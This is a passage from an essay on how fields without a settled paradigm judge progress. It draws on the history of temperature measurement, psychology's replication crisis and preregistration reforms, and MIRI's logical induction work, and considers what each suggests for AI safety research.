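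The argument's premise is therefore about half right. Chemists can contribute without a view on why chemistry matters, and they can use their field's standards to judge reliably whether they have solved a problem. Those standards are a much less reliable guide to which problem to work on than the argument assumes. Somebody still has to judge that, usually a supervisor, an employer or a few reviewers who may well disagree, and most chemists accept the decision. They can do so because a correct measurement remains correct, and someone may find a use for it decades later. An AI safety researcher has less of that protection if the work has to be useful before a particular kind of system exists. But this difference comes from the deadline, and it would matter just as much if AI safety had a paradigm.

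## Thermometry and how to measure progress without a standard

Electricians and chemists could usually see whether an experiment had worked. Silver, for example, either fell out of the acid or stayed in it. The makers of the first thermometers had no such check. A thermometer shows how far a fluid has expanded. To turn that into a temperature, its maker has to know whether the fluid expands evenly as it warms, which seems to require a working thermometer. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how investigators got past this problem and built the feedback loop they lacked.

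### The circular problem

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Chang's book, gives the problem in four steps.

1. We want to measure a quantity *X*, here temperature.
2. We can't observe *X* directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, *Y*, here the volume of a fluid.
3. The inference needs a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*).
4. To test the law we would have to know *X* as well as *Y*, and *X* is what we are trying to measure.

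Suppose a thermometer maker marks the fluid's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. Two thermometers made this way must agree at 0 and 100 but can disagree at other temperatures, as these readings show.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

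Water is easy to rule out, since it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees and so gives the same reading at two different temperatures. But nothing in the table favours mercury over alcohol.

### Fixed points and the trouble with boiling water

People took a long time to agree even on the end marks of the scale. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standards. The NYU notes list fixed points proposed between about 1600 and 1771, including the greatest summer heat, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. A fixed point has to occur at the same temperature every time, but nobody had a thermometer that could check this.

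People could already tell by touch that liquid in a glass tube generally rises as it gets warmer. Chang calls such a tube, without a meaningful numbered scale, a thermoscope. It can show that one thing is warmer than another but not by how much. It is also more consistent than touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water will then feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the thermoscope gives a single reading. So people who had first trusted the thermoscope because it mostly agreed with their hands could then trust it over their hands when the two disagreed. If its liquid returned to the same mark whenever they put it in melting ice, they had some reason to treat the temperature of melting ice as fixed.

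Boiling water was harder to use as a fixed point. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s by George Adams, instrument-maker to King George III, that marks two boiling points: "begins to boyle" at about 204°F and "water boyles vehemently" at 212°F. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to resolve the problem.

One of its members, the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, had already tried to find the temperature of "true" boiling, in water free of dissolved air. To remove the air, he shook a flask of water for four weeks, rarely putting it down. The water then reached 112.2°C before it exploded into vapour. The University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* says that he ended up no longer knowing what true boiling was. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and at 100°C in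 metal. When Chang repeated such experiments in 2004 and 2007, he easily found differences of 3°C between vessels.

All these investigators used thermometers whose makers had assumed that water boils at a definite temperature. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* explains why this did less damage than one might expect. Water reaches its most extreme temperatures before it boils, and cools once steady boiling starts. Ordinary water in a slightly dirty pot also contains enough air to boil near 100°C. In 1777 the committee found that it was better to hold the thermometer in the steam inside a closed vessel, where the reading hardly changed with the depth of the water or how fast it boiled.

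The committee also fixed a standard air pressure, but it could not have known everything its procedure depended on. About a century later John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature if the air contains no dust. The steam point had looked fixed partly because laboratory air was dusty. De Luc's question about the nature of boiling was a good one, and physicists returned to it in the nineteenth century, but instrument-makers could use the committee's procedure at once. At this stage the most productive work was finding a procedure that gave other people the same result, even if nobody could explain why.

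### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc also tried to find out which fluid was right between the fixed points. His idea was to make water of a known temperature by mixing. If he mixed a mass *m*₁ of water at temperature *t*₁ with a mass *m*₂ at *t*₂, and no heat escaped, the mixture should have the temperature

*t* = (*m*₁*t*₁ + *m*₂*t*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

Mixing equal amounts of water at freezing and boiling should produce a temperature exactly halfway between the two. De Luc's scale put boiling at 80, and he compared seven thermometers at a calculated temperature of 40. Mercury came closest at 38.6, followed by olive oil at 37.8, camomile oil at 37.2, thyme oil at 37.0, salt water at 34.9, alcohol at 33.7 and plain water at 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

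The formula assumes that it takes as much heat to warm water from 5 to 10 degrees as from 70 to 75. The chemist John Dalton rejected this in 1808. He argued that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed and lose some of their capacity for heat, which makes the mixture warmer than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who followed Lavoisier's theory of heat, had argued in 1803 that the mixture must be cooler. Mercury was further off than De Luc thought if Dalton was right, but one of the fluids De Luc had ranked lower might have been the accurate one if Haüy was. To settle the question, they would have needed a thermometer they could trust to measure how much heat water absorbs at different temperatures, so De Luc had moved the circular problem from mercury to water. But he had stated his assumption clearly enough for Dalton to say what was wrong with it.

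In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to settle by theory which fluid is best for a thermometer. He took heat to be a fluid, caloric, whose particles repel each other. For a gas of density *ρ* with an amount *c* of free caloric in each molecule, he derived a pressure *P* = *K*₁*ρ*²*c*² and a temperature *T* = *K*₂*ρc*². Dividing one equation by the other cancels *c* and gives *P* = (*K*₁/*K*₂)*ρT*. At constant density, a gas's pressure is therefore proportional to its temperature, which makes gas the ideal choice. Physicists still use a law of this form, but they no longer believe in caloric, and Laplace's contemporaries had no way to test his assumptions about it.

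### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to establish which thermometer gave the true temperature and asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Chang calls this test comparability. It relies only on the principle that a real quantity has one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, an experimenter can conclude that at least one is wrong without knowing the bath's true temperature.

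Regnault made mercury thermometers from four kinds of glass, calibrated them at the same fixed points, and compared them with an air thermometer. The table shows how many degrees each one read above or below the air thermometer.

| Air thermometer | Crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
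| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | not given | not given |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | not given | not given |

Glass expands too, and different kinds expand differently, so two mercury thermometers at the bottom of the table give readings 6.5 degrees apart. A maker could have specified one kind of glass, but without that rule "the mercury thermometer" could no longer serve as a standard.

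Regnault then varied the density of the air in his air thermometers. In one comparison, the pressures in the two instruments were 1,697 and 1,297 millimetres of mercury, yet they gave temperatures of 339.68 and 339.39 degrees. This 0.29-degree gap was the largest in the series. But a thermometer filled with sulphurous acid gas, now called sulphur dioxide, failed the test, differing from the air thermometer by almost three degrees at about 320.

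Regnault could do all this without deciding whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion, or whether water absorbs heat evenly. He did have to use mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in his apparatus's thin tubes. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, and mercury and air thermometers agree well at low temperatures. In any case, Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed.

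The French government had commissioned his measurements to supply data for the theory of the steam engine, but an assistant could tell whether two air thermometers agreed without knowing anything about engines.

### Kelvin's absolute scale

Regnault had found the most consistent thermometer available, but he had not shown that air expands evenly. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised the air thermometer as a practical standard but called its scale an "arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance.

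He found one in Sadi Carnot's theory of engines. Carnot had compared an engine to a waterwheel, with heat doing work as it falls from a hot body to a cold one. The most work that any engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. Thomson therefore proposed to define the degree so that a unit of heat does the same amount of work in falling through any one degree on the scale.

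Carnot's comparison implied that all the heat reaches the bottom, as the water does. Thomson agreed at the time and thought it "probably impossible" to convert heat into work, though a footnote mentions James Joule's evidence to the contrary. By 1851 Joule had convinced him. In 1854 the two of them gave a new definition,

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂,

where *Q*₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at temperature *T*₁ and *Q*₂ the heat it gives out at *T*₂.

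Both definitions are absolute in Thomson's sense, but they produce different numbers. According to the NYU notes, 200 degrees on the air thermometer is about 180 on the first scale and within a fifth of a degree of 200 on the second. Making temperature independent of any particular substance therefore did not settle which scale to use. Thomson called the second definition more convenient, and it left existing air thermometers almost right.

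He still had to connect absolute temperature to something he could measure, since nobody can build a perfect engine. He and Joule argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would read absolute temperature exactly. Real gases, unlike an ideal gas, cool slightly when forced through a narrow opening, and the two men used the amount of cooling to calculate how far off a real gas thermometer was. The correction was about 0.04 degrees at 40 degrees and 0.41 at 300.

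### Epistemic iteration

Joule and Thomson had measured that cooling with ordinary thermometers, the very instruments they meant to correct. A method that Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier used in 1887 makes it clearer why this is harmless. They wrote the law for a real gas as *pv* = (1 − *φ*)*RT*, where *φ* is its departure from the ideal. To estimate *φ* they had to know *T*, so they began by pretending that the air thermometer gave it. They got

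*φ* = 0.001173 (*p*/*p*₀)(*T*₀/*T*)³,

where *p*₀ is standard pressure and *T*₀ the melting point of ice. At that pressure and temperature *φ* is a little over a tenth of 1 per cent. Suppose the provisional value of *T* is wrong by a tenth of 1 per cent. Because *T* is cubed, *φ* will be wrong by about three tenths of 1 per cent of its own small value. The error left after one correction is therefore some three hundred times smaller than the correction itself. One can recalibrate the thermometer, estimate *φ* again and repeat. The method needs two further checks, that the corrections keep shrinking and that different gases lead to the same scale.

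Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers adopt a provisional standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Touch, the thermoscope, the mercury thermometer and the air thermometer each served as both the provisional standard and the better one. Chang compares the process to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he says "the foundation is never indubitable, the foundation is provisional".

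Sometimes the new stage extends the old one without contradicting it. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* gives the example of the freezing point of mercury. Henry Cavendish measured it by assuming that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes, which nobody had proved. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical thermometer, and their readings converged on about −40°C.

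Mathematicians who find the root of an equation by successive guesses can prove that the guesses approach an answer that already exists. Chang thinks nothing comparable is available for temperature. In the NYU notes on his later chapters, he says that closeness to the truth can't be a usable measure of progress, and that we should judge progress by qualities such as consistency, scope and simplicity. That seems right about the measures investigators could use at the time, but it doesn't explain why the instruments agreed.

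### What agreement can't show

Testing for comparability can rule out a type of thermometer but can't show that one is correct. Two types might each pass the test and disagree with each other, or every type might fail. Agreement within a type is also fairly weak evidence, because instruments of the same design can share an error. Regnault's tests gave no help above about 340°C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. According to NYU's notes, Chang finds the critics' methods as poorly established as Wedgwood's and says their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

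*On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties*, a LessWrong forum essay by a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI systems, suggests that if several measures agree without being designed to, they probably share a cause. But they might be tracking different properties that happen to rise and fall together in the range tested. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence of a shared cause when the instruments differ more and the range is wider. The same worry applies to proxy tasks in AI research, where success on a present system has to stand in for something nobody can test yet.

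The essay also questions whether AI capability resembles temperature. One model may be better at writing Python and another at translating Latin, and which is more capable depends on the tasks one cares about. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* similarly argues that, in medicine, researchers can standardise what "temperature" means but not what "quality of life" means. If so, a research community could repeat Regnault's test for years without converging on a single scale.

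### Whether the lessons carry over to theories of agents

Chang's book has a following among people who think about AI safety, and *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*, another LessWrong post, explains why. Its author admires the early investigators for starting without secure foundations and repairing them as they went, but concedes that classical physics has regularities that most subjects lack. One commenter suggested that temperature is unusually easy to measure, because objects in contact settle at the same temperature and so almost anything can serve as a thermometer. The author replied that this makes the history sound much cleaner than it was. That is true, but neural networks still have no comparable property that makes them easy to measure.

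Another commenter thought the comparison with pre-paradigmatic science was overrated and preferred to study complex engineering, such as the Apollo programme. The commenter thought AI safety researchers largely agree about ends but are confused about means, whereas physicists without a shared framework can disagree about what progress is. The commenter also expected theories of agents to look more like biology than physics, with few laws as simple as those for temperature. Until recently, the commenter added, researchers could not develop testable theories of agency because they had no artificial agents to study.

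The claim about ends is too generous, since AI safety researchers disagree about what would count as solving alignment. The last objection is the strongest, because every correction in thermometry, from touch to the absolute scale, depended on someone applying an instrument to a real object and reading the result. De Luc didn't know what boiling was, but he had water and a flask to study it with. A theorist writing about agents that did not yet exist could keep revising a definition but had no way to test it by measurement. AI agents are now in wide use, so researchers can at least begin to compare rough measures of properties such as goal-directedness. They still can't do this for systems much more capable than today's, which leaves them worse off than Wedgwood, who could test his clay in a kiln.

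## Psychology and the adoption of strict testing norms without shared theory

Unlike the thermometer makers, who had no agreed way to check their instruments, psychologists in the 2000s had an agreed way to check their results, but it misled them. They calculated a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. When the p-value fell below 0.05, they called the result statistically significant and could usually publish it. Many of these results did not appear again when other researchers repeated the experiments.

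Psychologists responded to the replication crisis with strict rules for testing hypotheses, although many of them thought the field had no shared theory to derive hypotheses from. Between 2009 and 2019, articles in the journal *Psychological Science* alone mentioned 359 different theories. Psychology's experience is a fair test of whether a field can usefully adopt the testing norms of a mature science before it has a shared theory.

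### What happened when psychologists repeated their experiments

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reported the first large set of replications, in which the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Each team chose a study from a limited pool, usually took the last experiment in the article, and picked one key result in advance. The teams asked the original researchers for materials and comments on the plan, then registered the plan publicly before they began. Their samples gave them, on average, a 92 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of the size first reported (their statistical power).

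Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 (36 per cent) were. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication fairly well. Among results with an original p-value below 0.001, 63 per cent replicated, compared with 18 per cent of those above 0.04. Surprising results replicated less often.

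Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. The Open Science Collaboration suggests that this is because cognitive psychologists tend to study larger effects and often test each person under several conditions, which gives more statistical power for the same number of people. This explanation is simpler than attributing the difference to cognitive psychology's better-developed theories.

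The largest project since then found a somewhat higher replication rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 49.3 per cent replicated when each paper was counted once. The project was part of SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that SCORE involved 865 researchers.

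| Discipline | Papers | Share that replicated | Median original correlation | Median correlation in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to decide whether the replication succeeded. When he combined each pair using methods that correct for bias in the original, he could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2 to 81.3 per cent of cases. So many of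 the effects that failed to replicate probably exist but are much smaller than first reported.

Most of these papers also date from before the reforms took hold, so the 2026 figures are a better guide to the size of the problem than to whether the reforms have worked.

### How many positive results are true

A little arithmetic shows how a field can follow its rules and still publish many false results. Suppose that a share *π* of the hypotheses that researchers test are true. Let *P* be the power of their tests and *α* the false positive rate, the chance that a false hypothesis passes anyway. The share of positive results that are true is then

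*πP* / (*πP* + (1 − *π*)*α*).

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with a statistical power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05. If half the hypotheses are true, they can expect 400 true positives and 25 false ones, so 94 per cent of their positive results are true. If only 100 are true, they can expect 80 true positives and 45 false ones, and the share drops to 64 per cent, even though they tested the hypotheses just as carefully.

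The contributions of theory and method are easier to see as odds. Dividing true positives by false positives gives

odds = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × [*P* / *α*].

The first bracket depends on how well researchers choose their hypotheses, which a good theory can improve, and the second depends on how they test them. With the values above, testing multiplies the odds by 16. To match the 94 per cent of a field with *π* = 0.5, a field with *π* = 0.1 would have to multiply the odds by 144, for instance by lowering *α* to about 0.0056.

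Before the reforms, the real false positive rate was often well above 0.05. If a psychologist measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one is significant, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Dropping awkward participants or trying several analyses has a similar effect. Small samples cause a different problem by lowering statistical power. The table gives the share of positive results that are true in each case.

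| Testing practice | *π* = 0.5 | *π* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *P* = 0.8, *α* = 0.05 | 94% | 64% |
| Small samples: *P* = 0.35, *α* = 0.05 | 88% | 44% |
| Best of five outcomes: *P* = 0.8, *α* = 0.23 | 78% | 28% |

Picking the best of five outcomes lowers the share of positive results that are true by 16 percentage points in the field with good hypotheses and by 36 in the field with poor ones. A field with little theory therefore has more to gain from strict testing, provided a fair number of its hypotheses are true. This is a reason not to wait until a field matures before testing strictly.

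The formula treats every hypothesis as either true or false, though many effects are real but tiny. It also counts hypotheses rather than theories, which is important in the dispute described below.

### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration is meant to keep *α* close to its official value. Before seeing any data, researchers write down their hypothesis, how many participants they will recruit, whom they will exclude and which analysis will decide the question. They deposit a dated copy in a public registry so readers can later compare the article with the plan. Medicine adopted this practice first, and by 2005 an international committee of medical editors was refusing to publish unregistered clinical trials.

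A preregistered study can still go unpublished if no journal will accept a negative result. In 2012, two journals therefore proposed a stricter format, the Registered Report.

1. Before collecting data, the researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still change it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the editors promise to publish the article whatever the results, provided that the researchers keep to the plan and interpret the results fairly.
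4. The researchers register the plan and carry out the study.
5. They submit the finished article. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence, but they may not reject the article because of how the results came out.

By 2021 more than 300 journals offered Registered Reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of 152 ordinary psychology articles and 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports.

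It is hard to believe that psychologists found support for 96 per cent of all the hypotheses they tested. Even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with 80 per cent power would have supported only about 80 per cent of them. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, argues that the literature is biased towards positive findings, and that this holds psychology back because science progresses by being wrong.

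The 44 per cent is harder to interpret. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens think the format plausibly reduces publication bias, false positives or both. But researchers may use it for riskier hypotheses because they know the journal will publish their study whatever the result, and those who choose it may be more careful to start with. Taking the figure at face value and assuming 80 per cent power gives 0.8*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*) = 0.44, so *π* is about 0.52. On that rough estimate, psychologists choose hypotheses better than their critics suggest.

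Parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, shows the limits of Registered Reports. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* published a version of them from 1976 to 1992, when mainstream psychologists had only discussed the idea. If one in a thousand of the field's hypotheses were true, fewer than 2 per cent of its positive results would be true, even with 80 per cent power and a false positive rate of exactly 5 per cent.

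### The dispute over theory

Some psychologists think the reformers did not address the underlying cause of the replication problem. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2019) argue in *A problem in theory* that much of the problem comes from the lack of a cumulative theoretical framework. Without one, research programmes grow out of personal intuitions, and researchers cannot tell whether a new finding is expected or is a surprise that needs extra scrutiny. Their example of such a framework is dual inheritance theory, which explains human behaviour by the evolution of both genes and culture.

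In *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) attribute the crisis to a weak link between theories and tests. In what they call discovery-oriented research, a theory doesn't strongly imply any particular hypothesis and only suggests where to look for effects that would support it. A researcher can search for a long time, counting each success in the theory's favour without ever having to count a failure against it. In theory-testing research, the theory does imply the hypothesis, so a negative result is evidence against the theory.

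Suppose a theory holds that people who feel socially excluded become more sensitive to physical pain. To test it, a psychologist has to assume that the experiment makes people feel excluded, that it doesn't affect their sensitivity to pain in some other way, and that they do the task as intended. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who criticised his field's use of statistics for decades, called the sequence of premises from theory to observable result a derivation chain. If the chain is loose, a negative result may only mean that one of the assumptions failed. A positive result may be just as uninformative, because the effect can be real for reasons unrelated to the theory. So an estimate of *π*, even a fairly high one, can't settle whether psychology's theories are any good.

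Theory might also raise the replication rate, but there is little evidence that it does. Economists share far more formal theory than psychologists do, yet in the 2026 project their papers replicated no more often. This is a weak test, since it rests on 24 economics papers and many economists study data without testing a theory. Still, if Muthukrishna and Henrich's argument is right, one would expect economics papers to replicate more often.

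*Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) argues that the reforms were necessary and that they exposed a deeper problem. A junior researcher who fills in a preregistration form has to state how large an effect the theory predicts and which result would count against it. Often neither can be derived from the theory, so the researcher enters a conventional "medium" effect or whatever the software suggests. Because these numbers are arbitrary, the result of the test will be too.

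Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues therefore want psychologists to spend more time on concepts and measures, and on finding out when an effect occurs, before they test hypotheses about it. Social psychologists, for example, borrowed the term "priming" from cognitive psychology, where the effects last seconds, and applied it to effects that supposedly last months. "Grit" correlates so highly with the older concept of conscientiousness that it may add nothing new. Scheel and colleagues recommend, among other things, exploratory experiments like Dufay's on electricity.

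Scheel and her colleagues' main example is research on *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched. An interdisciplinary group began with interviews, diaries, historical texts and observation of rituals to describe what triggers the feeling and how it feels in the body. From this they built a questionnaire and checked it in 19 nations. When they couldn't translate an item into one of the languages, they dropped it from every version, which also sharpened the concept. They first proposed that people feel *kama muta* when a close relationship suddenly intensifies. But people also reported it while listening to music alone, so the group revised the proposal to say that suddenly becoming aware of such a relationship might be enough. When Scheel and her colleagues wrote, the group could not yet test this because it had no reliable way to produce that awareness in a laboratory.

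The group's questionnaire and its concept each helped to correct the other, much as successive thermometers did.

*Arrested Theory Development* attacks the reforms more directly. It argues that the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research is misguided and that flexible theories are a better explanation of psychology's failures to replicate. A good theory is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adapt it to explain whatever happens. Preregistering a prediction does little to fix a theory that could have predicted the opposite.

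### The reformers' reply

Reformers answer that preregistration doesn't forbid exploration. Researchers only have to say which analyses they planned and which they thought of after seeing the data, and a Registered Report can contain both. Nosek and Lakens (2014), in *Registered Reports*, also argue that strict replications help build theory. If a theory predicts an effect in a new setting and the effect doesn't appear, researchers learn something about the conditions it depends on. Lakens later co-authored the paper arguing that hypothesis testers should test less, so the two positions are compatible.

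Exploration and strict testing also work well in sequence. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* describes confirmatory research as mainly avoiding false positives and exploratory research as mainly avoiding missed effects. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. Researchers first screen them all loosely, with a power of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.2, which leaves 95 true hypotheses and 180 false ones. They then test those 275 on new data with the usual *P* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.05. About 76 true hypotheses and 9 false ones pass, so 89 per cent of the final results are true, compared with 64 per cent from strict testing alone. The screening partly substitutes for a theory by raising *π* from 0.1 to about 0.35. It only helps if the researchers don't present the screening results as tests, and preregistration is a way to ensure they don't.

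The reply is right about the rules but less convincing about practice, because a field can permit exploration and still train its students to do almost nothing but test hypotheses. *Cortex*, one of the first journals to offer Registered Reports, later introduced a format called Exploratory Reports and received few suitable submissions. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues suggest that psychologists have little guidance on how to do exploratory work well or how to judge it.

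### Which norms needed theory

Several of the reforms would have helped at any stage. Reporting negative results, using large enough samples, labelling unplanned analyses and sharing data all make it easier to find out whether an effect exists, whatever theory people hold about it. Psychologists still follow some of these norms imperfectly. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to recalculate the results of 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2 per cent when they started from the researchers' final dataset, but only 28.4 per cent when they started from the raw data, because they often couldn't reconstruct how the researchers had cleaned the data and chosen whom to exclude.

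Sharing data matters all the more because competent analysts disagree. In another part of SCORE, more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 papers. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34 per cent gave nearly the same effect size. A preregistered plan commits a researcher to one analysis without showing that it is the right one. Judging that requires some understanding of what the variables mean.

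The demand for a precise hypothesis before every study did depend on theory, as did the rule that researchers should base their sample size on the effect they predict. Where a theory implied a definite prediction, these norms made the test more severe. Where none did, they encouraged researchers to invent numbers for their predictions and made honest description look second-rate. A rule that researchers must say in advance whether they are exploring or testing would have kept most of the benefit without these problems, and it is a better model for any verification rules AI safety might adopt.

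None of these norms required each researcher to know why the work mattered. The 270 people who repeated the 100 studies each needed to understand only one experiment, and the importance of an effect had little bearing on whether it replicated. Their colleagues could use the results whatever the replicators thought of the original question. But replication tested only whether an effect was there. As the Open Science Collaboration pointed out, any rival explanation of the original finding could explain a successful replication equally well. Psychology still needs people who know what the research is for to choose between those explanations and decide which effects deserve the effort.

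## Agent foundations and research without experiments

The researchers who started agent foundations had nothing to experiment on, unlike psychologists, who could repeat an experiment if they doubted its result. They wanted to work out what it means for a system to hold beliefs, pursue goals and reason about itself, and to do so before anyone built a system capable enough to be dangerous. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that dates its focus on agent foundations to 2013.

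MIRI's researchers started with concepts because the standard theory of a rational agent describes something nobody can build, an agent that is outside the world it acts on and instantly sees every consequence of what it knows. A real AI system is part of its world, runs on hardware that it might alter, and has limited time to think. If it considers handing its work to a more capable successor, it can't calculate in advance everything the successor will conclude, because a system that could do that wouldn't need the successor. The researchers hoped that a theory covering such cases would let people state precisely what alignment requires.

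### Logical induction

One of their best-known results concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Probability theory can handle ignorance about a coin toss but not about the 87,653rd digit of π. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues show why in *Logical Induction* (2016). Suppose the digit is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, and every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2. Under the rules of probability, if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even though anyone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly give 7 a probability of 10 per cent.

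Philosophers have known about this problem since at least 1950, but Garrabrant and colleagues admit that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". They therefore collected seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted a good reasoner to have. Their own proposal treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market.

1. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day.
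2. A slow, reliable process publishes more theorems over time, which gradually reveals which shares pay out.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, see the history of prices and place orders. They may compute for longer each day, but the time may grow only as a polynomial in the number of days.
4. The reasoner passes the test if no such trader can make unbounded profit from its prices while risking only a bounded loss.

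To make the last step exact, let *sᵢ*(*φ*) be the number of shares in sentence *φ* that a trader buys on day *i*, with a minus sign for sales, and let *Pᵢ*(*φ*) be the price. Let *W* be any assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems published by day *n*, with *W*(*φ*) equal to 1 for true and 0 for false. The trader's position is then worth

*Vₙ*(*W*) = Σ *sᵢ*(*φ*) × (*W*(*φ*) − *Pᵢ*(*φ*)),

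summed over all sentences and all days up to *n*. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, across every *n* and *W*, have a floor but no ceiling. A reasoner that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

Suppose the reasoner prices a sentence and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of both for $1.20 and will have to pay out exactly $1, making a safe profit of 20 cents. Making this mistake once does no harm, but a reasoner that kept making it would lose without limit. The reasoner learns about the digits of π in the same way. If it charges 30 cents for "the *n*th digit is a 7", a trader who sells will have to pay $1 about one time in ten, and so makes 20 cents a share on average. A run of sevens can't ruin the trader as long as it keeps its stakes small and waits for earlier digits to appear. To avoid unlimited losses, the reasoner has to lower its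 price towards 10 cents.

Some sentences refer to the market itself, such as one that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Below that price traders would profit by buying it, and above it by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do nothing at some price in between. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and each day looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, gives the main theorem, which is that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that publishes theorems.

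A logician can check the proof without holding any view about AI. That check would catch a faulty inference, but it can't show that the market test captures good reasoning. The evidence for that comes from the seventeen properties. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have only two of them (a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice), then proved that ten more follow. This is much better evidence than building in all twelve one at a time, because a definition can always be tailored to fit a list. The evidence is also stronger because most of the properties came from people who had no stake in the result and were not thinking about AI safety.

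The algorithm fails three of the remaining five, and it is unclear whether it meets the other two. One of the three requires belief in a general law to approach certainty as confirming examples accumulate, which no computable method can do while also keeping its beliefs consistent in the limit. The algorithm also does not run efficiently or direct its computation towards the decision at hand. Many of its guarantees hold only in the long run, so its beliefs could be poor for longer than anyone could reasonably wait. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

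Logical induction is an impressive answer to an old question about probability, and people could check it without knowing what it was for. Whoever chose the problem had to judge whether the result would make a dangerous AI system less likely, because none of the checks tested that.

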